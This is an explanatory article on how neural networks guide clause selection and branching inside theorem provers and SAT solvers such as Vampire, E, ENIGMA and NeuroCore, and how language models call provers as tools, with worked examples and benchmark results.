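# Neural networks inside automated theorem provers and language models that call provers as tools

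## How provers search and where a neural network can be attached

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find proofs. A user writes some assumptions and a conjecture in a formal language, and the program searches for a chain of logical steps from the assumptions to the conjecture. Engineers use these provers to verify software and chips, and mathematicians use them to fill in steps of formal proofs. Researchers have combined provers with machine learning since the 1990s, and now do so in two main ways. A small neural network can guide the search from inside the prover, or a large language model can direct the work and call the prover as a tool.

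Neural networks inside provers and language models that call provers both respond to the same difficulty. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) explains that many provers are complete in theory, meaning that they will eventually find a proof if one exists. In practice, the number of possible steps grows too large before they find it. The program has to choose which known facts to use, which inference to make next, what to substitute for a variable, how to split a problem into cases and which intermediate lemmas to try. These choices typically affect how long the search takes but not whether its result is correct. Experts have long designed rules for them by hand, sometimes with large gains, but better rules become harder to invent as problems grow more complex. A neural network could learn to make these choices instead.

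### Refutation and the saturation loop

Vampire and E are among the best-known provers for first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"). Both are search provers, programs that look for a proof or a solution by themselves, and both work by refutation. They add the negation of the conjecture to the assumptions and try to derive a contradiction. A contradiction shows that the assumptions and the negated conjecture cannot all be true, so the conjecture follows from the assumptions.

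Before the search starts, the prover rewrites everything as clauses, statements of the form "this or that or that". A contradiction then has a fixed shape, the empty clause, which is an "or" with no options left and so cannot be true. Here is a small problem in this form:

1. P(a)
2. not P(x) or P(f(x))
3. not P(f(f(a)))
4. Q(b)
5. not Q(x) or Q(g(x))

We can read P(x) as "domino x falls", a as the first domino in a row, and f(x) as the domino after x. Clause 1 then means that the first domino falls, and clause 2 that whenever a domino falls, so does the next. The conjecture is that the third domino falls, and clause 3 is its negation. Clauses 4 and 5 describe another row of dominoes, which is irrelevant to the conjecture.

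An inference combines two clauses into a new one. Put a for x in clause 2, and its first half, "not P(a)", clashes with clause 1. The other half has to hold, so the prover may add P(f(a)). Suppose that it makes only steps like this one, where a plain fact cancels the negated part of another clause. (Real provers restrict their inferences too. Without a restriction clause 2 would also combine with itself.)

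The prover organises these steps in a loop known as saturation. It keeps two sets of clauses, the unprocessed ones, which at the start are all the clauses of the problem, and the processed ones, of which there are none yet. In each round it selects one unprocessed clause, makes every possible inference between that clause and the processed ones, adds the results to the unprocessed set, and moves the selected clause to the processed set. The choice of the next clause is called clause selection. With good selections the dominoes take five rounds:

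| Round | Selected clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not P(f(f(a))) | none |
| 2 | P(a) | none |
| 3 | not P(x) or P(f(x)) | P(f(a)) |
| 4 | P(f(a)) | P(f(f(a))) |
| 5 | P(f(f(a))) | the empty clause |

No order does better, because the proof needs all five clauses. But if the prover instead begins with Q(b) and clause 5, which yield Q(g(b)), and always selects the newest clause after that, it derives Q(g(g(b))), then Q(g(g(g(b)))), and so on without end. Every step is logically correct, but the clauses needed for the proof never leave the unprocessed set, so the prover never finds a proof it could have reached in five rounds.

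Provers guard against this by selecting clauses fairly. *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (Schulz, 2026) describes fairness as the rule that no useful clause may be postponed forever. Selecting the oldest clause now and then is enough to satisfy it. In the domino example, always taking the oldest clause finds the proof in eight rounds. Always taking the shortest finds it in six or nine, depending on which of the two equally long rules the prover picks first. Schulz's prover E can mix the two preferences, and in his baseline setting it picks ten clauses by size for every one by age.

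Fairness guarantees that the prover eventually finds a proof, but this can take far too long. Suppose the question concerned the eleventh domino and the problem described ten irrelevant rows. A perfect selector would need 13 rounds, and oldest-first would need 123. Real problems are harder because their clauses combine with one another, whereas the irrelevant rows in this example never interact. *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance* (Goertzel, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2021) points out that the number of generated clauses typically grows with the square of the number processed. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) reports that Vampire can generate and evaluate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds.

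An ideal selector would pick only clauses that end up in the proof. Suda observes that such a selector must be intractable to compute, because it would nearly eliminate search from theorem proving. A prover therefore has to use an imperfect guess and balance its quality against the time spent making it.

Changing only the order in which a prover selects clauses can help it solve more problems. Schulz ran E on 19,351 problems from TPTP, the standard library of test problems for provers, with 60 seconds of processor time for each. E solved 8,600 of them when it selected clauses by size and age. It solved 9,010 when he changed only how it measures size, so that terms from the conjecture counted as short and E favoured clauses containing them. The change involved no learning, only a hand-made hint that clauses related to the goal are more likely to matter. These two settings and two others, which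 add definitions for the conjecture's terms to the problem, solved 9,804 between them, so different settings succeed on different problems. This is why provers rarely rely on one strategy, meaning one fixed set of options. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) advises users to run a portfolio, a schedule of many strategies in turn or in parallel.

### SAT solvers and SMT solvers

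SAT solvers are search provers for a simpler language, in which every variable is either true or false. Given a set of clauses, a SAT solver looks for values that make all of them true, or establishes that there are none. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver first decides, meaning it picks a variable and guesses its value. It then propagates, meaning that wherever a clause has only one option left, it makes that option true and follows the consequences. *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) works through an example that includes the clauses "not x7 or x8", "not x8 or not x9", "x9 or not x10" and "x3 or not x8 or x10". The solver has guessed that x3 is false, and now guesses that x7 is true. So x8 must be true, and x9 false. The third clause then forces x10 to be false, while the fourth forces it to be true. From this conflict the solver learns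 the clause "x3 or not x8", jumps back to the point where it had guessed x3, and concludes that x8 is false. It can keep the new clause for the rest of the run to avoid the same dead end under other guesses. If a conflict remains when there are no guesses left to take back, the clauses are unsatisfiable.

The choice of variable and value in the deciding step is called branching, and it plays much the same role in CDCL as clause selection does in saturation. *SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common hand-designed rule that gives priority to variables involved in recent conflicts.

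An SMT solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, extends a SAT solver with theories such as arithmetic. The SAT solver treats "x > 0" and "x < 0" as two unrelated variables, so it may set both to true. A separate theory solver for arithmetic detects the clash and supplies the clause "not (x > 0) or not (x < 0)", and the SAT solver continues with the extra clause. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives this example. If the SAT solver finds a solution that the theory solver accepts, the SMT solver returns "sat", usually with values for the variables. If no solution is possible, it returns "unsat". To prove a claim, the user therefore gives the solver the claim's negation. An "unsat" result proves the claim, so this too is proof by refutation.

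These programs can call one another. Vampire, for example, sometimes passes arithmetic to Z3. Bártek and colleagues illustrate this with the clause "P(x) or 0 > 3x or x ≥ 1", where x is any whole number. Z3 looks for a value of x that makes both arithmetic options false. Only x = 0 does, so Vampire can continue with the simpler clause P(0).

### Proof assistants, and why checking is easier than finding

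A search prover runs without help once started. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) describes Vampire as a push-button system, which stops only when it has an answer or runs out of time or memory. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or a model writes the proof and the machine checks it. The author mostly writes tactics, which are commands that carry out one proof step or a small search. A tactic might apply a lemma, rewrite with an equation or argue by induction. Some tactics start search provers. Tools called hammers send a goal to search provers and turn their answer into a checked proof. The best-known hammer is Isabelle's Sledgehammer.

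Tactics can be long, complicated programs, and they may contain bugs. According to the Lean reference manual, each tactic must produce a complete proof in a simple core language, and a minimal kernel, which only checks such proofs, must accept it. A faulty tactic can therefore fail but cannot make Lean accept a bad proof. The Rocq manual describes the same separation and concludes that users can install elaborate outside tactics without fear of their bugs. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whatever its source, so a language model can guess wildly without getting an invalid proof accepted, provided the kernel itself is sound.

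Such a small program can do the job because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Philipp illustrates this with the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", which cannot all be true. His proof has two lines. The first derives x from the first two clauses, and the second derives the contradiction from x and the remaining two. Each line also lists the clauses it uses, in order of use, so the checker does no search. Similarly, the domino proof consists of three inferences, and a checker has to go through only those three, however many rounds the search took.

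The work of checking a proof depends on its length, but finding the proof also includes the work spent on everything else the prover tried. The search may never end, because first-order logic is undecidable and no program can determine for every conjecture whether it has a proof. A prover that has run for an hour without success may be one second from finding a proof, or it may never find one.

### Which program runs the loop

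A neural network can help find proofs in two arrangements. They differ in which program controls the main loop, how often that loop calls the network, and what information the prover and the network exchange.

In internal guidance, the search prover controls the loop, and a learned component makes or ranks some of the prover's choices. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) uses a network with about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models. The network processes the whole problem once at the start, then scores each new clause during the search. Vampire always selects the clause with the best score. Vampire still makes every inference itself, so a bad network can make it follow the endless row of Q's but cannot make a false step look valid.

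With tool calls, the language model controls the loop. It sends a request to an outside program, waits for the result, and decides what to do next. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), the model writes an entire problem in the input language of SMT solvers and sends it to Z3, which has 30 seconds to solve it. The model gets back "sat", "unsat", or an error message if its code was faulty, and can then revise the code or give its answer. It has at most ten rounds. The model does not influence Z3's search while it runs.

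Provers generate clauses far faster than language models make tool calls. Goertzel and colleagues attached a network to E and ran the network on four graphics cards. In runs that reached the limit of 30 seconds of processor time, E generated about 63,000 clauses on average, or some 2,100 a second, and sent them to the network in roughly 244 batches. A language model that takes several seconds to write a reply could not evaluate clauses at that rate. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gave six language models ten turns each to write verified programs in Lean, and five of the six submitted code to Lean fewer than five times on average. Some sessions are longer. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), an agent that shortens Lean proofs took 10,679 turns over 60 problems, or about 178 per problem, which is still less than a tenth of the number of clauses E generated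 in one second.

The two directions are better distinguished by which component controls the search than by how often the network runs, which depends mostly on how much computation each choice takes. A SAT solver commonly makes more than 10,000 branching decisions a second, according to *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025), and no network of useful size can be evaluated that often without slowing the solver down badly. The paper's system therefore runs its network once, before the search, and the solver uses the resulting weights in every later decision. Sun and colleagues' network runs at most three times per problem in their test on SAT Competition problems. Both systems run a network less often than *Sequent-Prover* does, but both are still internal guidance because the solver controls the search and the network only influences its choices.

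A language model can also call a prover that has a neural network inside it. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an earlier agent in which language models write partial proofs in Lean and may pass the remaining gaps to AlphaProof, which uses its own network to guide a search through possible Lean proof steps. The agents that *OEIS Open* itself tests are much simpler. They have Lean and a few mathematical software packages, but no such prover to call.

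Researchers disagree about which arrangement is most worth pursuing, and four positions recur. Advocates of internal guidance, including Chvalovský and colleagues, think learning belongs inside the search, because a prover makes thousands of choices that nothing outside it could make in time. Advocates of tool calls, as in *Sequent-Prover*, want the language model to decide what to ask a solver and the solver to do the exact reasoning. A third group thinks a proof checker is enough. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), for example, the model writes a whole proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. A fourth group would use a language model only to improve the prover before it runs, either by supplying new lemmas, as in *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers* (2025), or new tactics, as in *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using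 Large Language Models* (2026).

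## The case for guidance inside the prover: choosing the next clause

Much of the work on learned guidance inside first-order provers comes from researchers around the Czech Technical University in Prague, including Josef Urban, Martin Suda, Jan Jakubův and Karel Chvalovský. They focus on clause selection because they consider it the most important choice in a saturation prover. Blaauwbroek and colleagues write that even small improvements in clause selection can have a huge effect on a prover's performance.

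The prover E has room to improve how it selects clauses, even in searches that succeed. *ENIGMA* (Jakubův and Urban, 2017) gathered the clauses that E had selected in several hundred successful searches on algebra problems. Only 6,821 of roughly 226,000, or about 3%, ended up in a proof.

Clause selection also suits machine learning because every proof the prover finds supplies labelled examples. The clauses in the proof are positive examples and the other selected clauses are negative ones, so nobody has to label them by hand. A better-guided prover then solves more problems, which supply more examples for the next round of training. Failed searches are less useful because, without a proof, nobody can tell which clauses were worth selecting. Learning therefore has to start from problems that the prover can already solve.

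Advocates add that a bad network cannot lead to a wrong proof, since the prover still makes every inference itself. But it can remove the prover's guarantee of eventually finding a proof, which depends on fairness, meaning that no clause is passed over forever. ENIGMA, the Prague group's system for E, usually leaves about half of the selections to E's ordinary rules, which ensure that old clauses get selected. Neural Vampire always selects the highest-scoring clause, so it may never select a low-scoring one. This hardly matters with a time limit of ten seconds, since even a fair prover might not reach such a clause in that time.

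### From symbol counts to graph networks

Schulz was already working on learned clause selection in the 1990s. In his approach, as Blaauwbroek and colleagues describe it, E turned clauses from earlier proofs into general patterns and used them to guide new searches. ENIGMA revived the idea in 2017 with a much simpler classifier, which had to be fast enough to judge every clause that E generates. It treats each statement in a clause as a tree of symbols and counts the chains of three symbols that run down the tree. In P(f(a)), for example, the chains are "positive, P, f" and "P, f, a". The classifier multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the clause useful. E then computes

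weight = γ × length + (1 if the label is "useful", 10 if not)

and selects the clause with the lowest weight. The user sets γ, which controls how much the length of a clause counts. Judging a clause takes on the order of 10 microseconds, about as long as E's own rules need.

Jakubův and Urban tested this on 200 problems from a 2016 prover competition. E solved 22 of them with a strong ordinary strategy and 41 with the best mix of that strategy and the classifier. The figure of 41 slightly overstates the gain, because it comes from the best of 17 settings reported on these same problems, but 12 of the 17 solved at least 31. The classifier depended on the old preference for short clauses. With γ at zero, so that length no longer counted, E solved only 16 to 18 problems, fewer than with no learning.

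ENIGMA also showed that accuracy is a poor measure of guidance. The classifier labelled 97.6% of its training clauses correctly but recognised only about one useful clause in eight. Calling every clause useless would have scored 97.0%. Jakubův and Urban then added new proofs to the training data and repeated each useful clause ten times. Accuracy fell to 93%, but the classifier recognised 82% of the useful clauses and E solved five more competition problems. Suda (2021), in *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History*, likewise found that a classifier should favour accepting clauses, because accepting a useless clause wastes some time, whereas rejecting a necessary one can block the proof.

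The next ENIGMA systems used decision trees, which sort clauses through a series of yes-or-no tests on their features. On 57,880 problems from the library of Mizar, one of the oldest proof assistants, the trees raised the number solved within ten seconds each from 14,933 to 25,397 (Goertzel 2020, *Make E Smart Again*). These trees used the names of symbols, which works only if a name means the same thing in every problem. In *ENIGMA Anonymous*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2020) removed the names. One version used trees and recorded only how many arguments each symbol takes. Another used a graph neural network, which infers a symbol's role from the clauses it appears in. From a baseline of 14,966 problems, the trees reached 24,347 and the graph network 23,262, so most of the earlier gain did not depend on names.

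Suda meanwhile built Deepire, an extension of Vampire that ignores a clause's content and evaluates it only by the axioms it descends from and the rules that produced it. In *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer* (Suda, 2021), three rounds of training raised the number of solved Mizar problems from 20,197 to 28,947. One first-round network solved 25,805, but a network trained without being able to tell the axioms apart solved only 21,400, so about four-fifths of the first-round gain came from recognising particular axioms of the Mizar library.

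*The Isabelle ENIGMA* (Goertzel, Jakubův and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to problems from Isabelle's Sledgehammer. Within 15 seconds, its system solved 25.3% more problems than the best earlier version of E. Some of this gain may come from a second learned component for premise selection, which is choosing the library facts to give the prover.

The Mizar work culminated in a very large evaluation, which Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023) describe in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*. In 2014 Urban had offered to bet up to 10,000 euros on several predictions, including that machines would prove 60% of Mizar's theorems by 2024. Without human help, a portfolio of methods came close, proving 58.4% of the theorems in a test set within 420 seconds each, against 40.6% of the library in the previous large evaluation about ten years earlier. Given only the facts that the human author had used,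 the provers reached 75%, up from 56%.

The 75% figure counts every theorem that any method proved during about 17 months of experiments, including runs of ordinary Vampire, so it does not measure what one guided prover can do. ENIGMA's strongest single strategy is a better measure. Tested on problems not used in training, it solved 56.4% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, as many as all the methods in the earlier evaluation combined.

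By then ENIGMA consisted of several filters applied in sequence. One of its proofs shows that the closure of the rational numbers between a and b is the whole interval from a to b. E generated about 400,000 clauses while searching for this proof. A first model set aside 133,869 of them because their parents seemed unlikely to combine usefully, though E could return to them if it ran out of other clauses. E then removed 83,871 redundant clauses, and a set of fast decision trees rejected another 64,364. This left some 125,000 for the slower graph network to score. E selected fewer than 5,000 clauses in all and found a proof of 359 steps.

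### How the Vampire network scores a clause

The network that Chvalovský and colleagues use in Vampire today follows a design that Suda published in 2025. It has four connected parts. The first runs once before the search, and the other three run during it.

The first part is a graph neural network. Once Vampire has turned the problem into clauses, it builds a graph with nodes for the clauses, the terms inside them, the variables, the symbols and the types of object. Edges connect each clause to its statements, each term to its parts, and each symbol to the places where it occurs. Every node starts with a few facts, such as how many arguments a symbol takes or whether a clause comes from the conjecture. The network turns each node's facts into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In each round, it uses learned weights to compute a new vector for every node from the node's own vector and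 the average of its neighbours' vectors. The current version runs five rounds.

In the domino problem from the previous section, the two rows of dominoes look almost the same in the graph, which leaves out names, because each row has one starting fact and one rule. The main difference is clause 3, the negated conjecture, whose node is marked as the goal. In the first round this mark affects the vector of the statement P(f(f(a))), and in the second the vector of the symbol P. Two more rounds carry it from P to clauses 1 and 2. Clauses 4 and 5 are further away in the graph, so the mark reaches them later, if at all. The final vectors can therefore differ between the relevant row and the irrelevant one.

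The second part of the network computes a vector for each derived clause. When Vampire derives P(f(a)) from clause 2 and P(a), this part combines the vectors of the two parent clauses with a vector for the inference rule. It can then use the new vector as an input when P(f(a)) becomes a parent itself. If a clause has more than two parents, the network averages the vectors of all but the first. Two identical clauses can receive different vectors if Vampire derived them differently.

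The third part handles the content of the clause. It computes a vector for f(a) from those for f and a, then one for P(f(a)) from those for P and f(a). For a clause with several statements, it adds up their vectors. All variables share one vector, so r(x, y) and r(y, x) get the same result. Suda accepted this loss for simplicity and speed.

Suda describes the second and third parts as generalisations of the two traditional criteria. The age of a clause is essentially the depth of its derivation, and its size is the number of symbols in it. A network that processes the derivation and the symbols could learn to reproduce either number, or learn something more useful.

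The last part turns all this into a score:

score = v · ReLU(W[d, t, s] + b)

The vector d represents the clause's derivation, t represents its content, and s contains 12 simple features, including the clause's age and size and whether it descends from the conjecture. W, b and v contain learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In Suda's 2025 version, d and t have 32 numbers each, so the scorer takes 76 numbers and returns one.

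Suda also tested the scorer with some inputs removed. Removing only the derivation vector, the content vector or the simple features made little difference. With just one of the three left, the guided prover barely beat the ordinary one. He suspects the inputs can partly replace one another because the simple features already include age and size.

The score of a clause never changes during a run, so the network cannot follow a plan such as selecting one kind of clause first and another kind later. Suda chose this restriction because Vampire would need more computation to keep the clauses in order if their scores changed at every step. He also notes that the best hand-made rules largely ignore the progress of the search too.

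### Learning from recorded searches

Vampire reruns each successful search and records a trace for training the network. The trace lists the unprocessed clauses at each selection and marks those that later became part of the proof. The network is trained to score these proof clauses higher than the other clauses that were unprocessed at the same moment.

Suppose that U is the set of unprocessed clauses at one selection, and G is the set of proof clauses among them. Each clause C has a score s(C). The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

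p(C) = exp(s(C)) / Σ exp(s(D)), summed over every D in U

The loss for this selection is the average negative logarithm of the shares of the proof clauses:

loss = −(1/|G|) Σ log p(C), summed over every C in G

Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, averaged over all selections in a trace and then over all solved problems. Suda gives every solved problem equal influence, no matter how many traces it has.

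Here is how this works at one moment in the domino problem. The prover has processed clauses 1, 2 and 3 and has derived P(f(a)). Three clauses are waiting, of which only P(f(a)) belongs to the proof. The scores in this table are invented for illustration:

| Unprocessed clause | In the proof? | Score before training | Share | Score after training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(f(a)) | yes | 1 | 24.5% | 3 | 84.4% |
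| Q(b) | no | 2 | 66.5% | 1 | 11.4% |
| not Q(x) or Q(g(x)) | no | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 4.2% |

Before training, Vampire would select Q(b) because it has the highest score. The loss is −log 0.245, or about 1.41. Training pushes the score of P(f(a)) up and the other scores down in proportion to their shares, so at first it pushes Q(b) down about seven times as hard as the rule below it. With the later scores, Vampire selects P(f(a)), and the loss is about 0.17.

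Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to all three would change nothing. When several proof clauses are waiting, the loss is lowest if their scores are equal and far above the rest. At the start of the domino problem, for instance, clauses 1, 2 and 3 would ideally each get a third of the probability. The formula doesn't specify their order, which makes sense here because the prover needs all three.

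The formula comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its choices. In theory, the prover would pick clauses at random according to their shares, but Vampire takes the one with the highest score because random sampling seemed to require too much computation. Suda also departs from the usual method by rewarding every waiting proof clause at every step. Rewarding only the step that completes the proof would match the prover's situation more closely, but learning from such a rare reward would take an enormous amount of trial and error.

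ENIGMA learns from less information than Suda's method. It trains a classifier on all the clauses selected during a search, to separate useful clauses from useless ones. This discards the order of events and leaves out the many clauses that E generated but never selected. Suda's loss compares each proof clause with all the clauses competing with it at the time. This is closer to what the network has to do in a real search, though his 2025 paper leaves a direct comparison to future work.

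The whole process is a loop:

1. Vampire tries the training problems within a time limit.
2. It repeats the successful searches and records their traces.
3. The training program adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss.
4. Vampire tries the problems again with the new network.

In the first round the network is still random, so Vampire uses its ordinary selection rule. Chvalovský and colleagues run 25 rounds, which take about a day and a half on TPTP with a 128-core server. When Suda instead let a random network guide the first round, Vampire still ended up better than with its ordinary rule, so the network does more than copy that rule. Vampire did better still when the network began by learning from the ordinary rule.

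### Gains on problems of the same kind

In 2025, Suda trained networks on 15,000 of the 19,477 first-order problems in TPTP and tested them on the rest. With about ten seconds per problem, Vampire guided by the best network solved 20% more of the test problems than Vampire's default strategy. This is a net gain, because the time limit includes running the network. On test problems that both versions solved, a guided Vampire needed 5.5 times fewer clause selections on average, and more in only 7.2% of cases. TPTP is a demanding test because its problems come from many fields and use many encodings, and Suda found very few earlier reports of machine learning improving a prover's performance on it.

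He then trained a network on the whole collection with about 39 seconds per problem. Over 30 rounds, Vampire solved 130 problems with the top difficulty rating, meaning no system had solved them when TPTP last calculated its ratings. TPTP had no record of any system ever solving 49 of them. Given five attempts at each problem, the default strategy solved two with the top rating. The 130 solutions come from repeated attempts with many versions of the network, so they are a poor guide to how many a single run would find, but they show that the gains extend beyond easy problems.

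In 2026 Chvalovský and colleagues extended the test to four collections. They trained a separate network for each, always starting from Vampire's default strategy, and allowed about 12 seconds per problem:

| Collection | Problems counted | Default Vampire | Guided Vampire | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (training problems) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar (test problems) | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
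| Isabelle (test problems) | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| CoqHammer (test problems) | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

CoqHammer is the hammer for Rocq, and its problems come from Rocq libraries. All four rows show substantial gains, but some are stronger evidence than others.

The TPTP row has no separate test set. Chvalovský and colleagues argue that the loop can only keep solving new problems if the network generalises, since it cannot have trained on a problem that Vampire has not yet solved. This is true of each new solution, but the final total is still somewhat inflated, because the network goes on training on problems once Vampire has solved them, and the researchers pick the round with the best result on those same problems. The effect seems small on TPTP, judging by the basic version of Suda's experiment, which did have a test set and showed a gain of about 21% on training problems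 and 18% on unseen ones.

The difference is much larger on CoqHammer, where the gain was 248% on training problems and 93.5% on test problems. The researchers suggest this may be because they separated the two sets more strictly. They took the CoqHammer test problems from different software packages, so the network had not been trained on the lemmas and definitions in them. They split the Mizar and Isabelle problems at random, so closely related theorems could appear in both sets. The CoqHammer result is therefore the best evidence that a network can help with a new project in a familiar format, although guided Vampire still solved only 15% of these CoqHammer problems.

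A percentage gain also depends on the starting point. Vampire's default strategy solves 31% of the Mizar test problems, which leaves more to gain than on Isabelle, where it solves 44%. Guided Vampire's absolute result on Mizar is still impressive. It solved 62% of the test problems in about 12 seconds each, while ENIGMA's strongest strategy had solved 56.4% in 30 seconds using graphics cards. The hardware and test problems differ, so this comparison is only rough.

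The gain on Isabelle may be smaller partly because the network had too little training data. Its test results there stopped improving after about five rounds while its training results kept rising, which suggests that it had begun to memorise the training problems. The researchers used 15,000 of the 276,363 available problems and plan to try more.

Neural guidance helps even a strategy that a computer search has already improved, so its gains don't come only from repairing a mediocre default. Chvalovský and colleagues searched Vampire's options for a better strategy on TPTP, then trained a network for it. The strategy solved 9,265 problems without the network and 11,264 with it, a gain of 21.6%. These gains are for a single strategy on the collection used to train the network. They shrink in a large portfolio of strategies, and a network usually does worse than the default strategy on a collection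 it has not trained on.

### Removing the prover's own restrictions

Provers also limit the number of clauses by forbidding many inferences. A term ordering, for example, allows the prover to replace a complicated term with a simpler one but not the reverse. Other rules restrict which parts of a clause the prover can use in an inference. Researchers designed these restrictions so that the prover can still find a proof whenever one exists.

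In the domino problem, the prover could only use a plain fact to cancel the negated part of another clause. Without this restriction, clause 2 can combine with itself to give "not P(x) or P(f(f(x)))", meaning that whenever a domino falls, so does the one two places later. Such rules can shorten a proof. To show that the eleventh domino falls, the restricted prover needs 11 inferences, ten to get there and one for the contradiction. An unrestricted prover needs only six, three to derive rules for jumps of two, four and eight places, two to jump two places and then eight from the first domino, and one for the contradiction. But it can also derive rules this proof doesn't need, such as those for jumps of three, five, six or seven places and the matching rules for the other row, so it may have many more clauses to search through.

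In 2020, Goertzel switched off E's ordering and its limits on inferences, and replaced its elaborate selection rules with a simple mix of clause age and size. With five seconds per problem, this stripped-down version solved 3,872 of the 57,880 Mizar problems, while a strong ordinary strategy solved 14,526. With decision trees choosing every clause, the stripped-down version solved 15,990. But the trees had learned partly from proofs by stronger versions of E. When they learned only from the stripped-down version's own proofs, it solved 121% more problems than it had without them, for a total of fewer than 9,000.

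Chvalovský and colleagues repeated the idea with Vampire's neural network on TPTP. They removed the ordering constraints from Vampire's inference rules and compared the result with the default strategy:

| Strategy | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Without ordering constraints | 40.4% | 61.3% |
| Default | 55.3% | 70.3% |

With the network, the unconstrained version beat the ordinary default by six percentage points, so learned clause selection can more than make up for the loss of a restriction that took researchers decades to develop. The ordering constraints still help, though. They add 14.9 points without the network and 9.0 points with it, so the network makes up for only about two-fifths of that gain. The best results come from combining the two, as Goertzel also found with E.

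The experiment did not establish that the shorter proofs possible without ordering constraints are an advantage in practice. During a 20-day search for new strategies, the unconstrained version with its network was for a long time the only one to solve a few very hard problems, mostly in set theory, but a strategy with the usual constraints eventually solved them too.

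## Guidance inside SAT, SMT and other solvers

A network must make each choice even faster inside a SAT solver than inside Vampire. Selsam and Bjørner (2019), in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, point out that one run of a network on an industrial formula may take hundreds or even thousands of milliseconds, long enough for the solver to make thousands of decisions. The hand-made branching rules also take little computation and are already very good. The main design question is therefore how often to run the network, and researchers have tried many decisions, fixed or varying intervals, and only once before the search.

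### How a network scores variables

Most of these systems first turn the formula into a graph. A literal is a variable or its negation. The usual graph has a node for every literal and every clause, and its edges join each clause to its literals and each literal to its negation. Take this formula:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b
5. c or d
6. not c or e

The first four clauses cannot all be true, so the formula has no solution, whatever the values of c, d and e. A set of clauses that cannot all be true is called an unsat core. Guessing values for a and b leads directly to the contradiction, while guessing values for c, d and e does not help the proof.

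Selsam and Bjørner's network, NeuroCore, predicts which variables appear in the unsatisfiable core. It starts by giving every literal and clause a vector of 80 ones, then runs four rounds of message passing. In each round, it first updates every clause's vector using its current value and the sum of its literals' vectors. It then updates every literal's vector using its current value, the sum of the vectors of the clauses that contain it, and the vector of its negation.

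In the example, all six clauses look the same at first because each has two literals. The literals a, b and their negations each occur in two clauses, c, "not c", d and e each occur in one, and "not d" and "not e" occur in none. The first round therefore separates the literals into these three groups. The second round also separates c from d, because the negation of c occurs in a clause and the negation of d does not. After the last round, a small network combines each variable's two vectors into one score. With suitable weights, a and b score higher than the other variables, although the network never uses their names.

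*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* introduced NeuroSAT in 2018, a neural network trained to predict whether a formula has a solution from only a yes or no label for each training formula. When the training formulas had small unsat cores, the network learned to detect them, and in 98% of test cases its vectors for the core's literals formed a separate cluster. NeuroSAT cannot replace a solver because its answers can be wrong. Later systems build on its design but keep the solver and use the network only to influence the solver's choices.

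### Running the network during the search

Graph-Q-SAT runs its network at every decision, up to a fixed limit, and then leaves the rest of the search to the solver MiniSat. Kurin, Whiteson and colleagues trained it by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that does not need good decisions to be labelled by hand (*Can Q-Learning with Graph Networks Learn a Generalizable Branching Heuristic*, 2019). For every variable without a value, the network estimates the total future reward of making it true and of making it false. The solver takes the option with the highest estimate. Each decision that does not finish the problem earns a reward of −0.1, so an estimate of −2 means roughly 20 more decisions. After each step, training moves the estimate towards the reward for that step plus the highest estimate for the new situation.

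Kurin and colleagues trained the network on 800 random formulas with 50 variables. With the network, MiniSat needed fewer than half as many decisions on similar formulas, and only about a quarter as many on satisfiable formulas five times as large. The network helps most at the start, because MiniSat normally picks variables from recent conflicts and chooses poorly before any have occurred. Letting the network make only the first ten decisions was enough to improve the search, and it used little enough computation that MiniSat finished sooner on formulas with 250 variables. The same network was much less useful on graph colouring, a kind of problem it had not been trained on. On the largest of these problems, MiniSat needed about 1.5 times as many decisions with the network as without it.

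NeuroCore runs less often. It works by changing the scores that MiniSat already uses to choose variables:

score(x) = Σ ρ^(t − i), summed over every conflict i that involved x

Here t is the number of conflicts so far and ρ is 0.95, so the contribution of a conflict halves after about 14 more conflicts. Every 100 seconds, the modified MiniSat runs the network on the original clauses and as many learned clauses as fit, and overwrites all the scores with the network's predictions. The new scores fade within a fraction of a second, since solvers reach around 10,000 conflicts a second. This brief push is meant to move the search to a more important part of the problem, where the ordinary rule takes over again.

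Selsam and Bjørner created training data by splitting competition and scheduling problems into easier ones until Z3 could solve them within a minute. They collected 150,000 unsatisfiable formulas and recorded which variables each proof used. They then tested three modified solvers on the 400 main problems of the 2018 SAT Competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The modifications increased the number of problems solved from 187 to 205 for MiniSat, from 186 to 206 for Glucose, and from 161 to 170 for Z3.

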